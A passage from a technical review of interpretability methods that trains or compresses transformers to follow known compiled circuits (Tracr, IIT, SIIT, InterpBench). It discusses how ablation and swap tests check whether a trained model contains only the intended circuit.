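$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3/5 & 4/5 \\ -4/5 & 3/5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the last token of "bos x a c x", `is_x` is 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1/2. After the rotation, the stream contains 1/5 and 11/10, neither of which is the value of a variable. A head that used to read `is_x` with the weights 1 and 0 now uses the weights 3/5 and 4/5, and still gets $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{11}{10} = 1$. A typical rotation of all 14 dimensions would turn a single nonzero reading weight into 14, but the 14 features would still be at right angles, so none would interfere with another. Superposition therefore has to be identified from the overlaps in $WW^T$, because a rotation without superposition can also produce many nonzero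 weights.

The same algebra works in larger transformers. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) rotates a transformer's stream, adjusts the weights that read it, and finds that the outputs match the original's to about 14 decimal places. Without the adjustment, the function changes. The only obstacle is normalisation between the stream and the weights. Tracr's models don't have it, and RMSNorm, a common form that divides the stream by its overall size, is harmless. *ARO* (2026) shows that jointly rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream leaves the function of a transformer with RMSNorm exactly the same.

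Rotating a compiled model makes it more realistic in one respect. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), independently trained transformers with the same architecture differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation of the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia model failed on another, but after a single rotation it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. A random rotation would be extremely unlikely to leave all the variables along the axes, as they are in a compiled model. Rotating the compiled model preserves the known algorithm, but it doesn't remove the zero components or lookup tables, or introduce superposition.

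### Looser versions of the method

Lindner and colleagues considered two looser designs, one with a different matrix for each layer and one with separate matrices for reading and writing. These are more realistic but leave less certainty about which algorithm the model runs. No one appears to have published a test of either on a Tracr model. Bereska and colleagues added a ReLU to the reading step, but they kept one matrix for both reading and writing. Their ReLU also comes between the stream and the layer's weights, so one can't multiply the matrix into those weights to get an ordinary transformer.

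A different matrix for each layer would let the model reuse space. In `frac_prevs`, no layer after the first MLP needs the token features, and the answer takes up no space until the second attention layer. But information written with one layer's matrix would have to remain readable with another's. To free up dimensions, the model would also need an extra matrix between layers to convert the stream and drop whatever later layers don't need. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that some methods for pruning trained models already rotate the stream separately for each block, aligning it with its principal components to decide what to delete. It also cites measurements showing that the directions a trained model uses shift from layer to layer, which a single shared matrix can't imitate.

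The risk of losing the algorithm is clearest when the compressed model has separate reading and writing matrices. Suppose the writing matrix gives `tokens:x` a direction but writes `is_x` as zero, and the reading matrix reads both features from the `tokens:x` direction. The first MLP of `frac_prevs` still outputs a 1 at every "x", but the writing step erases it. The attention head still gets the right value for `is_x` because it reads the token instead. All the layer outputs and final answers match the compiled model's, so both losses can be zero even though deleting the MLP would not change the result. With a single shared matrix, the model also reads as zero any feature it writes as zero, so this complete bypass is impossible.

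Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) also unfroze the compiled weights of Tracr models, but to study fine-tuning rather than to make the models more realistic. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they compiled a model that counts one letter and trained it to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. With a small learning rate, the model kept attending to the old letter. A larger learning rate changed the attention pattern, but only when the data didn't offer this shortcut. A compiled mechanism can therefore survive further training, depending on the learning rate and the data, and correct answers alone don't show whether it has.

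Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, started from a pretrained language model, GPT-2-large. They fine-tuned it so that a learned linear map could recover a compiled model's residual stream from GPT-2's own, while also training it to answer the task correctly and keep its predictions on ordinary text unchanged. They tested three programs, which count the letter "x", add two integers and check whether each type of bracket balances. The resulting models scored between 95% and 99.9% on test data similar to the training data. The researchers could read the programs' variables from the stream. In the bracket model, adding noise to the directions that held the answer did more damage than adding it to random directions.

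However, the models often failed on unfamiliar inputs that the compiled programs would have handled correctly. The table compares the models with versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned without the compiled model.

| Unfamiliar input | With the compiled model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets: balanced except for one missing bracket | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Addition: carrying through every digit | 47.8% | 49.1% |
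| Counting: only the letter "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: every "y" replaced by "z" | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The last row shows most clearly that this model doesn't run the compiled program in general, even though its stream contains the program's variables on familiar inputs. The counting program ignores every letter except "x", so replacing "y" with "z" shouldn't change the count, but accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that future work should transfer the program's causal structure as well as its variables. Gupta and colleagues had already taken this approach in 2024 by training new networks to respond to interventions as the compiled model does.

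## How can an ordinary network be trained to follow a known circuit?

Gupta and colleagues leave the compiled model unchanged and train a second transformer from scratch to match its behaviour. Gradient descent sets all of the new transformer's weights. The behaviour to match includes the compiled model's answers and how those answers change when researchers alter one of its steps.

### Swapping activations between inputs

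An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. A researcher runs the model on the source and records the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the base, replaces that component's activation with the recorded one, and continues the run. The notation $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ denotes the resulting output for a model $M$, base $b$, source $s$ and component $V$.

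*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains the idea with a program that adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's first sum, 3, with the source's, 9, makes the program output 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works in the same way also outputs 12 when a researcher makes the same swap in the component that holds the first sum. If that component instead holds the sum of all three numbers, the network outputs 15, even though both networks give the same answers without the swap.

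In `frac_prevs`, the same kind of swap, applied to the first MLP, can reveal that a model bypasses that MLP, which the losses used for linear compression can miss. With "bos x a c x" as the base and "bos a x x a" as the source, the compiled model outputs the source's fractions after the swap: 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. A model whose attention head reads the letters directly from the embedding would still output the base's fractions, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

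### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). It needs a high-level model $M^H$, which is the known algorithm written as a graph of steps, and a low-level model $M^L$, which is the network. The researcher also chooses an alignment $\Pi$, which assigns one or more of the network's components to each step. For a step $V$, the loss is

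$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big),$$

where Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy or squared error. In other words, the algorithm's output after a swap serves as the correct answer for the network after the same swap.

A tiny network from the paper shows why training on correct answers doesn't already achieve this. The network has to answer "true" only if both of its inputs, $p$ and $q$, are true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, it has two hidden units,

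$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1. The sums for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so every answer is right. In the high-level model, one step holds $p$ and the other holds $q$. Now take a base in which only $q$ is true and a source in which only $p$ is true. Swapping the step for $p$ makes both values true, so the high-level model answers "true". In the network, the sum after the swap is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". Each unit also depends slightly on the other unit's input, and the network needs both of these small contributions to get above 1.

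With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two steps to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network gets 6 of them wrong, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on aligned nodes that give the high-level model's output, is 26/32, or 81.25%. One training step on one of the failed swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers. Larger networks have too many pairs to check, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample.

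Each training step on a swap runs the network twice, once on the base and once on the source. The error flows back from the output to the swapped component and then into the source run, where it trains the earlier layers to compute the right value for that component. It also flows back through the base run, where it trains the rest of the network to use that value correctly.

Geiger and colleagues developed IIT mainly to make networks generalise better, and tested it on networks for images, navigation commands and language. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three it should name. The training data left out some digits in some positions, and the test data included these combinations. Ordinary training gave 0% accuracy, while a variant of IIT that also swaps activations between different positions in the image gave 94%. IIT without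 this variant gave 0.09%.

The language experiment bears more directly on compiled models. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge how two sentences are logically related. Adding more varied training examples gave perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, while IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. IIT worked almost perfectly when they aligned the intermediate step with layer 6 or later, and less well with the first few layers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes, also warns that results can depend on the alignment.

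### What IIT leaves unchecked

Geiger and colleagues prove that when the IIT loss is zero, swaps of aligned nodes have the same effect in the network as in the high-level model. But IIT never swaps the non-aligned nodes, so the proof doesn't cover them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-node network that should compute $3x + 2$, where only one node belongs to the circuit. Suppose this node computes $3x + 2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. The table shows what happens when the base is 1 and the source is 4.

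| Swapped node | $3x+2$ | $x$ | $-x$ | Output | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5 | 1 | -1 | 5 | 5 |
| $3x+2$ (aligned) | 14 | 1 | -1 | 14 | 14 |
| $x$ (non-aligned) | 5 | 4 | -1 | 8 | 5 |
| $-x$ (non-aligned) | 5 | 1 | -4 | 2 | 5 |

IIT checks only the second row, where the network's output is correct. The last two rows show that the other nodes also affect the output, although nothing in the high-level model corresponds to them.

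In this example the extra nodes cancel out, but non-aligned nodes can also perform part of the algorithm. Consider a transformer for `frac_prevs` in which the first MLP is aligned with `is_x` and a head in the second attention layer is aligned with the averaging step. Suppose a non-aligned head in the first attention layer computes the fraction, the MLP copies it, and the aligned head copies it from the MLP to the output. Swapping either aligned node then gives the source's fractions, as in the compiled model, so the IIT loss is zero even though the averaging happens in a head outside the circuit.

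Gupta later discussed the proof on his website. Geiger and colleagues say that a network with zero IIT loss meets an established definition of causal abstraction, but that definition also covers interventions on parts of the network outside the circuit. Gupta had Claude write out a formal counterexample, a network with zero IIT loss whose output flips after an intervention on a hidden unit outside the circuit. What Geiger and colleagues proved is still true, but it is too weak to justify treating the high-level model as the whole explanation.

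### The strictness loss and the behaviour loss

Gupta and colleagues' solution is to swap the non-aligned nodes too, and to penalise the network if its output changes. They call the method strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). For a non-aligned node $V^L$, the strictness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\Big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. In the $3x+2$ example, swapping the node that computes $x$ gives 8 instead of 5, for a squared error of 9. In the `frac_prevs` example, swapping the first-layer head changes the fractions, so training pushes the averaging out of that head.

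A third loss, the behaviour loss, compares the network's output with the correct output when no swap is made. Without it, the network could learn to give correct outputs only when a swap is made. Geiger and colleagues had already proposed this loss for IIT.

For each batch of base and source inputs, the original SIIT algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a step of the high-level model at random and look up the components aligned with it.
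2. Swap that step in the high-level model and record the output. The high-level model itself doesn't change during training.
3. Swap the aligned components in the network and compare its output with the recorded one. Multiply the loss by its weight and update the network.
4. Pick a non-aligned component at random, swap it, and compare the network's output with the correct output for the base. Multiply by the strictness weight and update the network again.
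5. Run the network on the base without a swap, compare its output with the correct one, and update the network a third time.

Training continues until the network meets a target or time runs out. One target is strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of swaps on non-aligned nodes that leave the output unchanged.

Gupta and his co-authors also tried blocking gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well as the strictness loss, which made the output of some nodes outside the circuit much smaller. Gupta suspects the other two methods did worse because the residual streams were very small and the weights started out random, so nodes outside the circuit would keep adding noise to the dimensions that the circuit needs.

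The strictness loss allows non-aligned nodes to add a constant to the output. Suppose the correct output is $3x + 2$, the aligned node computes $3x$, and a non-aligned node always outputs 2. The sum is correct after every possible swap, so all three losses are zero even though the network needs the non-aligned node to get the right answer. The strictness loss also applies only to inputs from the task, so a node that is constant on those could still vary on others.

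SIIT avoids the problem Lindner and colleagues had with their compressed sorting model, which encoded a position differently from the compiler. A swap replaces a component's entire output, and the losses depend only on the final answer, so the encoding doesn't matter. The labels for an SIIT model therefore identify which component carries out each step, but not how it represents the result. They also don't describe what happens inside a component. Gupta and colleagues note that a head could do its job through which positions it attends to, what it copies from them, or both.

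### Building the InterpBench models

InterpBench is Gupta and colleagues' collection of 86 transformers trained with SIIT. The high-level model is a Tracr-compiled transformer in every case except the hand-written circuit described below. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs, and the other 59 come from the existing TracrBench collection. The paper evaluates 16 of the compiled cases, including `frac_prevs`, and the team added the other 69 later. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the original tasks and found some didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered `frac_prevs` one of the five most robust.

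The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas compiled ones usually have one or two. This leaves spare heads that don't belong to the circuit, as one would expect in a natural model. Each head has half the internal dimension of a compiled head. The residual stream is as wide as a layer's heads combined, and the MLPs are four times as wide as the stream.

The alignment maps each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. For `frac_prevs`, the first MLP has to compute `is_x`, and one head in the second attention layer has to do the averaging. All other heads and MLPs are non-aligned.

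Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 main models on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs and validated it on another set a fifth as large. The compiled model supplied the correct outputs. The loss was cross-entropy for programs with categorical outputs and mean squared error for numerical ones. The optimiser was Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 512. The IIT and behaviour losses always had a weight of 1. The strictness weight was 0.4 for nine of the models, between 0.5 and 1 for six, and 10 for `frac_prevs`.

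They stopped training when a model reached 100% on both IIA and SIIA on the validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Under this rule, a model had to match the known circuit before training ended, whereas Lindner and colleagues trained their compressed models for a fixed number of steps and checked the match afterwards.

SIIT doesn't need a compiler as long as someone can write down the high-level model. Gupta and colleagues show this with indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had earlier described a circuit for this task in the language model GPT-2 small, and the team wrote a simplified version by hand with three steps:

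1. Find a name that occurs twice and output the position where it first occurred, or -1 if there is none.
2. Copy the name at that position and pass it on as the one to suppress.
3. Raise the scores of all names except the suppressed one.

The transformer trained to follow this circuit has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Each of the three steps corresponds to an entire layer, so the known circuit is less precise here than in the compiled cases. The IIT and strictness losses apply only to the last token of the output, while an ordinary cross-entropy loss trains the model to predict the other tokens. The IIT and strictness losses count ten times as much as the cross-entropy loss.

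### One update instead of three

Anders and Garriga-Alonso changed SIIT while trying to train several circuits into one transformer. The original algorithm updates the weights separately for each of its three losses, which troubled them because the network then moves towards the minimum of each loss in turn. A single update on the combined loss would be more natural, but Gupta and colleagues had found that it worked less well, and Anders got the same result with Adam's default settings.

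He suspected that the Adam optimizer was giving too much weight to old gradients. Adam scales each update by a running average of past squared gradients, and a setting called $\beta_2$ determines how far back that average reaches. The default of 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, and 0.9 covers roughly the last 10. With $\beta_2$ lowered to 0.9, a single combined update was enough for the models to converge.

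Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed which nodes the strictness loss swaps. The original algorithm swaps one non-aligned node at a time. If a transformer has two spare heads, one of them is always intact, and the transformer might learn to use whichever one that is. For example, both heads could do the same job as the head in the circuit, and a later MLP could discard the output of whichever one doesn't fit the input. Interpretability researchers have seen this "backup behaviour" in language models, where some components become active when others are disabled.

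The new version swaps each non-aligned node with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so it swaps any given pair of them together a quarter of the time, however many there are. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that backup behaviour occurred under the old version, but they don't measure how often.

Swapping several nodes at once greatly increases the number of possible swaps. A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer has ten nodes: eight heads and two MLPs. If two of them belong to the circuit, there are $2^8 = 256$ combinations of the other eight, and each additional node outside the circuit doubles that number. Random sampling makes this manageable for small models, but Gupta gives this exponential growth as one reason he now thinks the approach doesn't scale.

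Gupta and colleagues adopted the main changes for the 69 models they added later:

| | 16 main models | 69 later models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates per batch | three | one |
| Non-aligned nodes swapped | one | each with probability 1/2 |
| Adam's $\beta_2$ | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 |

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the weights of the losses. The behaviour and strictness losses both reward the right answer, but the behaviour loss encourages the network to use all its parts, while the strictness loss discourages it from using the spare ones. They therefore weighted each at 0.4 and kept the IIT loss at 1, because matching the high-level model is the hardest part of training. Their IIA is also more demanding because it tests every aligned node on each validation batch and averages the results, whereas the original code tested only one.

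The training data must also be chosen carefully. Anders and Garriga-Alonso wrote a circuit that checks whether brackets balance. Almost all random strings of brackets are unbalanced, so a model can score about 99% by always answering "unbalanced". Most swaps would also leave the correct answer unchanged, so they would teach the network little. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a dataset that included balanced strings and strings that fail only one of the circuit's two tests.

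### How reliably does the training work?

Gupta and colleagues tried different strictness weights on four randomly chosen tasks, training for at most 10 passes through the data. On average, a weight of 0.5, half that of the other two losses, worked best. With smaller weights, the spare nodes affected the output more often, and the test scores fell by up to 20%. With larger weights, the IIA fell instead, but the test scores fell by at most 10%. The best weight also depends on the task, as the weight of 10 for `frac_prevs` shows.

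The random starting weights also matter. On seven tasks with 10 seeds each, the average standard deviation after 20 passes was about 9 percentage points for IIA, 8 for SIIA and 7 for ordinary accuracy. Results varied a lot on some tasks and barely at all on others. These runs were short, and some ended before reaching 100%. A failed run is easy to recognise from its low scores, so researchers can discard it and try another seed or weight.

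Some of the later models scored slightly below 100%. One that computes `frac_prevs` on longer inputs has an IIA of 100% and an SIIA of 99.98%, and one that counts how often each token occurs has an SIIA of 99.6%.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested SIIT's reliability on a larger scale in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, using 30 more programs from TracrBench. One program didn't compile within their time limit. Of the 29 transformers they trained, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving 8 usable. The programs that InterpBench hadn't already used may be harder, but the result suggests that the success of the published models doesn't carry over to an arbitrary RASP program without further tuning.

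Tan and colleagues also examined the released InterpBench models and counted 84 based on RASP programs. They excluded one as defective and found that 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. This is less surprising given that many of the programs only apply a function, such as a square root or a cube, to each number. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels 163 components across 84 InterpBench circuits, or about two per circuit. So most of the evidence that SIIT works comes from very small circuits.

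SIIT can train larger and more varied networks than those in InterpBench. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses it to train many transformers to follow the same compiled program. These transformers have two to six layers, two to eight heads and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. The only requirement is that each has at least as many layers and heads as the compiled transformer.

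These transformers all start from random weights. Anders and Garriga-Alonso asked whether SIIT or a similar method could instead make a pretrained model rely more fully on a circuit it already has, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate a behaviour's circuit in GPT-2, and tests the condensed circuit with interchange interventions based on the published IOI algorithm. For the heads that signal which name to suppress, IIA was 64.5% in the unmodified model and 93% in the condensed circuit. For the heads that produce the final answer, it was 99.5% in both.

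## Do the trained models contain the intended circuit and nothing more?

Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until every aligned-node swap they tested on the validation data gave the compiled model's output. By this test, the models contain the intended circuit. Whether they contain anything more depends on what the non-aligned nodes do. Swapping these nodes one at a time almost never changes the answer, but removing them all at once often does.

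### Swapping one node at a time

Gupta and colleagues measure how much a node matters by its node effect. For a node $V$, a base $b$ with the correct output $y_b$, and a source $s$, it is

$$\text{effect}_V(b, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) \neq y_b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A node's effect is the share of swaps that change the answer, measured over many pairs of inputs. For programs with numerical outputs, such as `frac_prevs`, an answer counts as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more. A non-aligned node should have an effect of 0.

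To find out what the strictness loss contributes, Gupta and colleagues also trained IIT versions of the models, with the same settings but a strictness weight of zero. Many non-aligned nodes in these versions had a large effect, whereas in 12 of the 16 SIIT models every non-aligned node's effect rounded to 0.00. The highest value in any SIIT model was 0.09, for a node in `frac_prevs`, and the next highest was 0.04, in a model that extracts the unique tokens from a sequence.

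In 11 of the SIIT models, every aligned node had an effect of 1.00. In the others, some effects were lower, and an aligned node in the model that repeats its input had an effect of 0.00. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the same swap may also leave the compiled model's answer unchanged. So a small effect doesn't prove that a node is outside the circuit.

The node effect would miss a swap that shifts a model's probabilities without changing its top answer. For five of the categorical tasks, Gupta and colleagues therefore also report a score based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as replacing the whole input with the source. The scores clearly separated aligned from non-aligned nodes in the SIIT models, but not in most of the IIT models.

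The same test separates circuit nodes from other nodes much less clearly for a circuit that researchers found by hand. Gupta and colleagues applied it to the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 sentences. The average node effect was 0.028 inside the circuit and 0.009 outside it. A quarter of the nodes in the circuit had an effect of 0.008 or less, which is no more than the median outside it. These figures exclude the first layer's MLP, which has an effect of 0.999. The original study of the circuit didn't examine that MLP, so the standard list of circuit nodes omits it.

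In the SIIT model trained on a simplified IOI circuit, the median effect of nodes in the circuit was 0.99, and no node outside it had an effect above 0.001. The difference from GPT-2 is probably due in part to redundancy, because several heads in GPT-2 do the same job and swapping one leaves the others to do it. Small effects in GPT-2 make the published circuit a poor ground truth for testing other methods, though they don't show that the circuit is wrong.

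### Removing nodes instead of swapping them

SIIT trains a network to withstand activation swaps, so a fairer test uses an intervention that the network wasn't trained on. Gupta and colleagues tried mean ablation, which replaces a node's activation with its average over the data, and zero ablation, which replaces it with zero.

Mean ablation of single nodes gave nearly the same result as swapping. The highest effects of non-aligned nodes were again 0.09 in `frac_prevs` and 0.04 in the unique-token model, with none above 0.01 elsewhere. Under zero ablation, however, at least one non-aligned node had an effect in eight of the 16 models. The worst case was the model for the program that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Its non-aligned nodes had a median effect of 0.750, and zeroing one of them changed every answer. The aligned nodes had effects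 between 0.82 and 0.98, so zero ablation doesn't separate the two groups in this model.

Gupta and colleagues then ablated all the non-aligned nodes at once, leaving only the intended circuit working normally. If the circuit were the whole mechanism, accuracy would stay at 100%. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Program | Highest effect of one non-aligned node, zeroed | Accuracy with all of them at their mean | Accuracy with all of them at zero |
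| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `frac_prevs` | 0.428 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Opening minus closing brackets | 1.000 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Repeat the input | 0.000 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.067 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0.100 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classify emojis by sentiment | 0.000 | 100% | 100% |

Across all 16 models, accuracy ranges from 0% to 100% when every non-aligned node is set to its mean, with a median of about 86%. Testing nodes one at a time can miss their combined effect. In the model that repeats its input, zeroing any single non-aligned node has no effect, but zeroing all of them lowers accuracy by more than a third.

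### How badly does frac_prevs fail?

An accuracy of 0.0% for `frac_prevs` sounds like a complete failure, but it depends on counting any answer that is off by 0.05 or more as wrong. Gupta and colleagues repeated the calculation with wider tolerances, still with all the non-aligned nodes at their mean:

| Tolerance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

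The correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so the wider tolerances are very easy to meet. A model that always answered 1/2 would never be off by more than 0.5. On the input "bos x a c x", where the correct answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, it would get two of the four right at a tolerance of 0.1 and three at 0.25. The accuracy of 84.1% is therefore weak evidence that the circuit alone still computes the fraction.

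None of the ablated model's answers are within 0.05 of the correct ones. Random noise around the correct answers would have left some that close, so the result suggests that ablation shifts the outputs systematically. Such a shift could leave much of the computation intact. The model might, for example, still compute the right fraction but add 0.2 to it. Gupta and colleagues don't report whether the ablated model's answers still rise and fall with the correct ones, which would help distinguish this case from a model that no longer counts.

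### Constants, small shifts and backups

Constant contributions, which the strictness loss allows, probably explain the zero-ablation results. If the right answer in `frac_prevs` depends on a non-aligned head that always adds 0.3, swapping or mean-ablating that head leaves the 0.3 unchanged, but zero ablation removes it and makes every answer wrong.

Gupta and colleagues looked for this by measuring the size of each node's activation and how much it varied. Most of the non-aligned nodes with a large effect under zero ablation had small activations that varied little. Their example is a head in the last layer of `frac_prevs`, with an effect of 0.42 and an activation size of 1.51 ± 0.55. This activation isn't very constant, although its variation may lie in directions that don't affect the answer. They couldn't explain some cases, notably the last MLP of a model that counts words by their length.

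Natural models contain such constants too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other questions, or with the average across questions, made almost no difference. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model depends on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular question.

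A node's constant contribution doesn't make an SIIT model unrealistic. Whether it makes the circuit incomplete depends on how we define a circuit. A node that always adds 0.3 isn't part of the circuit if we count only nodes that pass on information about the input, but it is if we count everything the model needs to get the right answer.

Constants can't explain the losses under mean ablation, though, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, however many nodes are involved. When accuracy falls to 63% or 0%, at least some non-aligned nodes must be varying in a way that affects the output.

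One possibility is that many small effects add up. The `frac_prevs` model has four heads in each of its two layers, so eight of its ten nodes are non-aligned. If each shifted the answer by just under 0.05, no single ablation would count as a change, but together they could shift it by almost 0.4. Another possibility is the backup behaviour that Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected. Training did not directly discourage it in the 16 main models.

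This kind of redundancy is common in language models. In a second experiment, Yavuz tested three small language models on questions that require two facts, such as who the villain is in the film whose hero is Simba. For each question, Yavuz took 12 neurons and tested the effect of overwriting each of their 4,096 subsets. Overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

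Gupta and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that ablating many nodes at once can push a network's activations far from anything it normally encounters, and that realistic models would have the same trouble. They also point out that numerical tasks are scored more strictly, since a categorical answer doesn't change as long as the right option still scores highest. Both points are reasonable, and the categorical models do hold up better. But the first means only that the test can't settle whether the non-aligned nodes are irrelevant.

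*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) supports this caution, finding that interventions commonly produce unnatural activations and that the harm varies. Keeping activations closer to normal reduces the risk of triggering hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

Zero ablation can also make an important node look unimportant. In the spam model, swapping an aligned node changed every answer, but zeroing it changed none. A better test would swap all the non-aligned nodes together, using their activations on one other input, so that each node has a value the model produces and the values are consistent with each other. The 69 later models should do better on this test because they trained with about half of their non-aligned nodes swapped at once, but Gupta and colleagues report the joint ablations only for the 16 main models.

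### What the training leaves open

SIIT treats each head and each MLP as a single unit, so it doesn't determine how a head computes its step. Suppose a head has to pass on whether an "x" has occurred so far. It could attend only to an "x" and copy a mark from there, or it could attend to all positions equally and average the marks, so that any result above zero means yes. Swapping the whole head can't distinguish the two methods. When Gupta and colleagues score circuit-finding tools that work at a finer level, they account for this by counting a whole head as found if the tool finds any part of it.

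A component may also carry more information than its label suggests. The first MLP in `frac_prevs` has to pass on whether a token is "x", but it could also pass on whether the token is "a", as long as no later node uses this. None of the guarantees extend to unfamiliar inputs, because all the swaps use inputs from the task.

A correct circuit is also less interesting when the task is pure memorisation, and most of the models with the cleanest results have tasks of this kind. In eight models, zeroing non-aligned nodes showed no effect on the answer, and seven of these apply a fixed rule to each token separately, such as deciding whether a word's length is odd or even. A lookup table can do that, so the non-aligned nodes have little to contribute. In the other eight models, zeroing a non-aligned node can change the answer. These include the models for the five tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso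 considered most robust: `frac_prevs`, the bracket program, classifying tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting unique tokens.

### Could a different explanation pass the same tests?

Even a perfect score on every swap might not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

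They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, and could interpret each one as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for where in the network each algorithm's steps could be located. They found 159 such mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

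Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of mappings, but only up to about four gates.

Researchers often learn an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and then swap some of those coordinates rather than swapping neurons or heads directly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every output remains reachable from every layer.

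In practice, the network didn't even need to be able to do the task. A flexible enough map reached an IIA of 100% on IOI in language models with random weights. The match evidently came from the map rather than the model. The map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training data, so testing on new inputs can expose some of these false matches.

The general proof does not apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, but the problem remains. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a map that links two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. They used such a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia-1B continues with a singular or a plural verb, although English verbs do not depend on the subject's gender.

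Their second example, the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed that feature. Swaps along the learned directions changed the tens digit as predicted, but the model evidently didn't need those directions to add, since deleting them only reduced its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%.

Most of this doesn't apply to SIIT, because the researcher fixes the mapping before training. `is_x` belongs to the first MLP, and every swap replaces that MLP's entire output. SIIT doesn't search through thousands of possible locations or learn a mapping function that could do the computation itself. In the 2025 paper's terms, it uses the identity map, the least flexible one. Training still optimises for a high IIA, but by changing the network, so the match reflects how the network responds to swaps.

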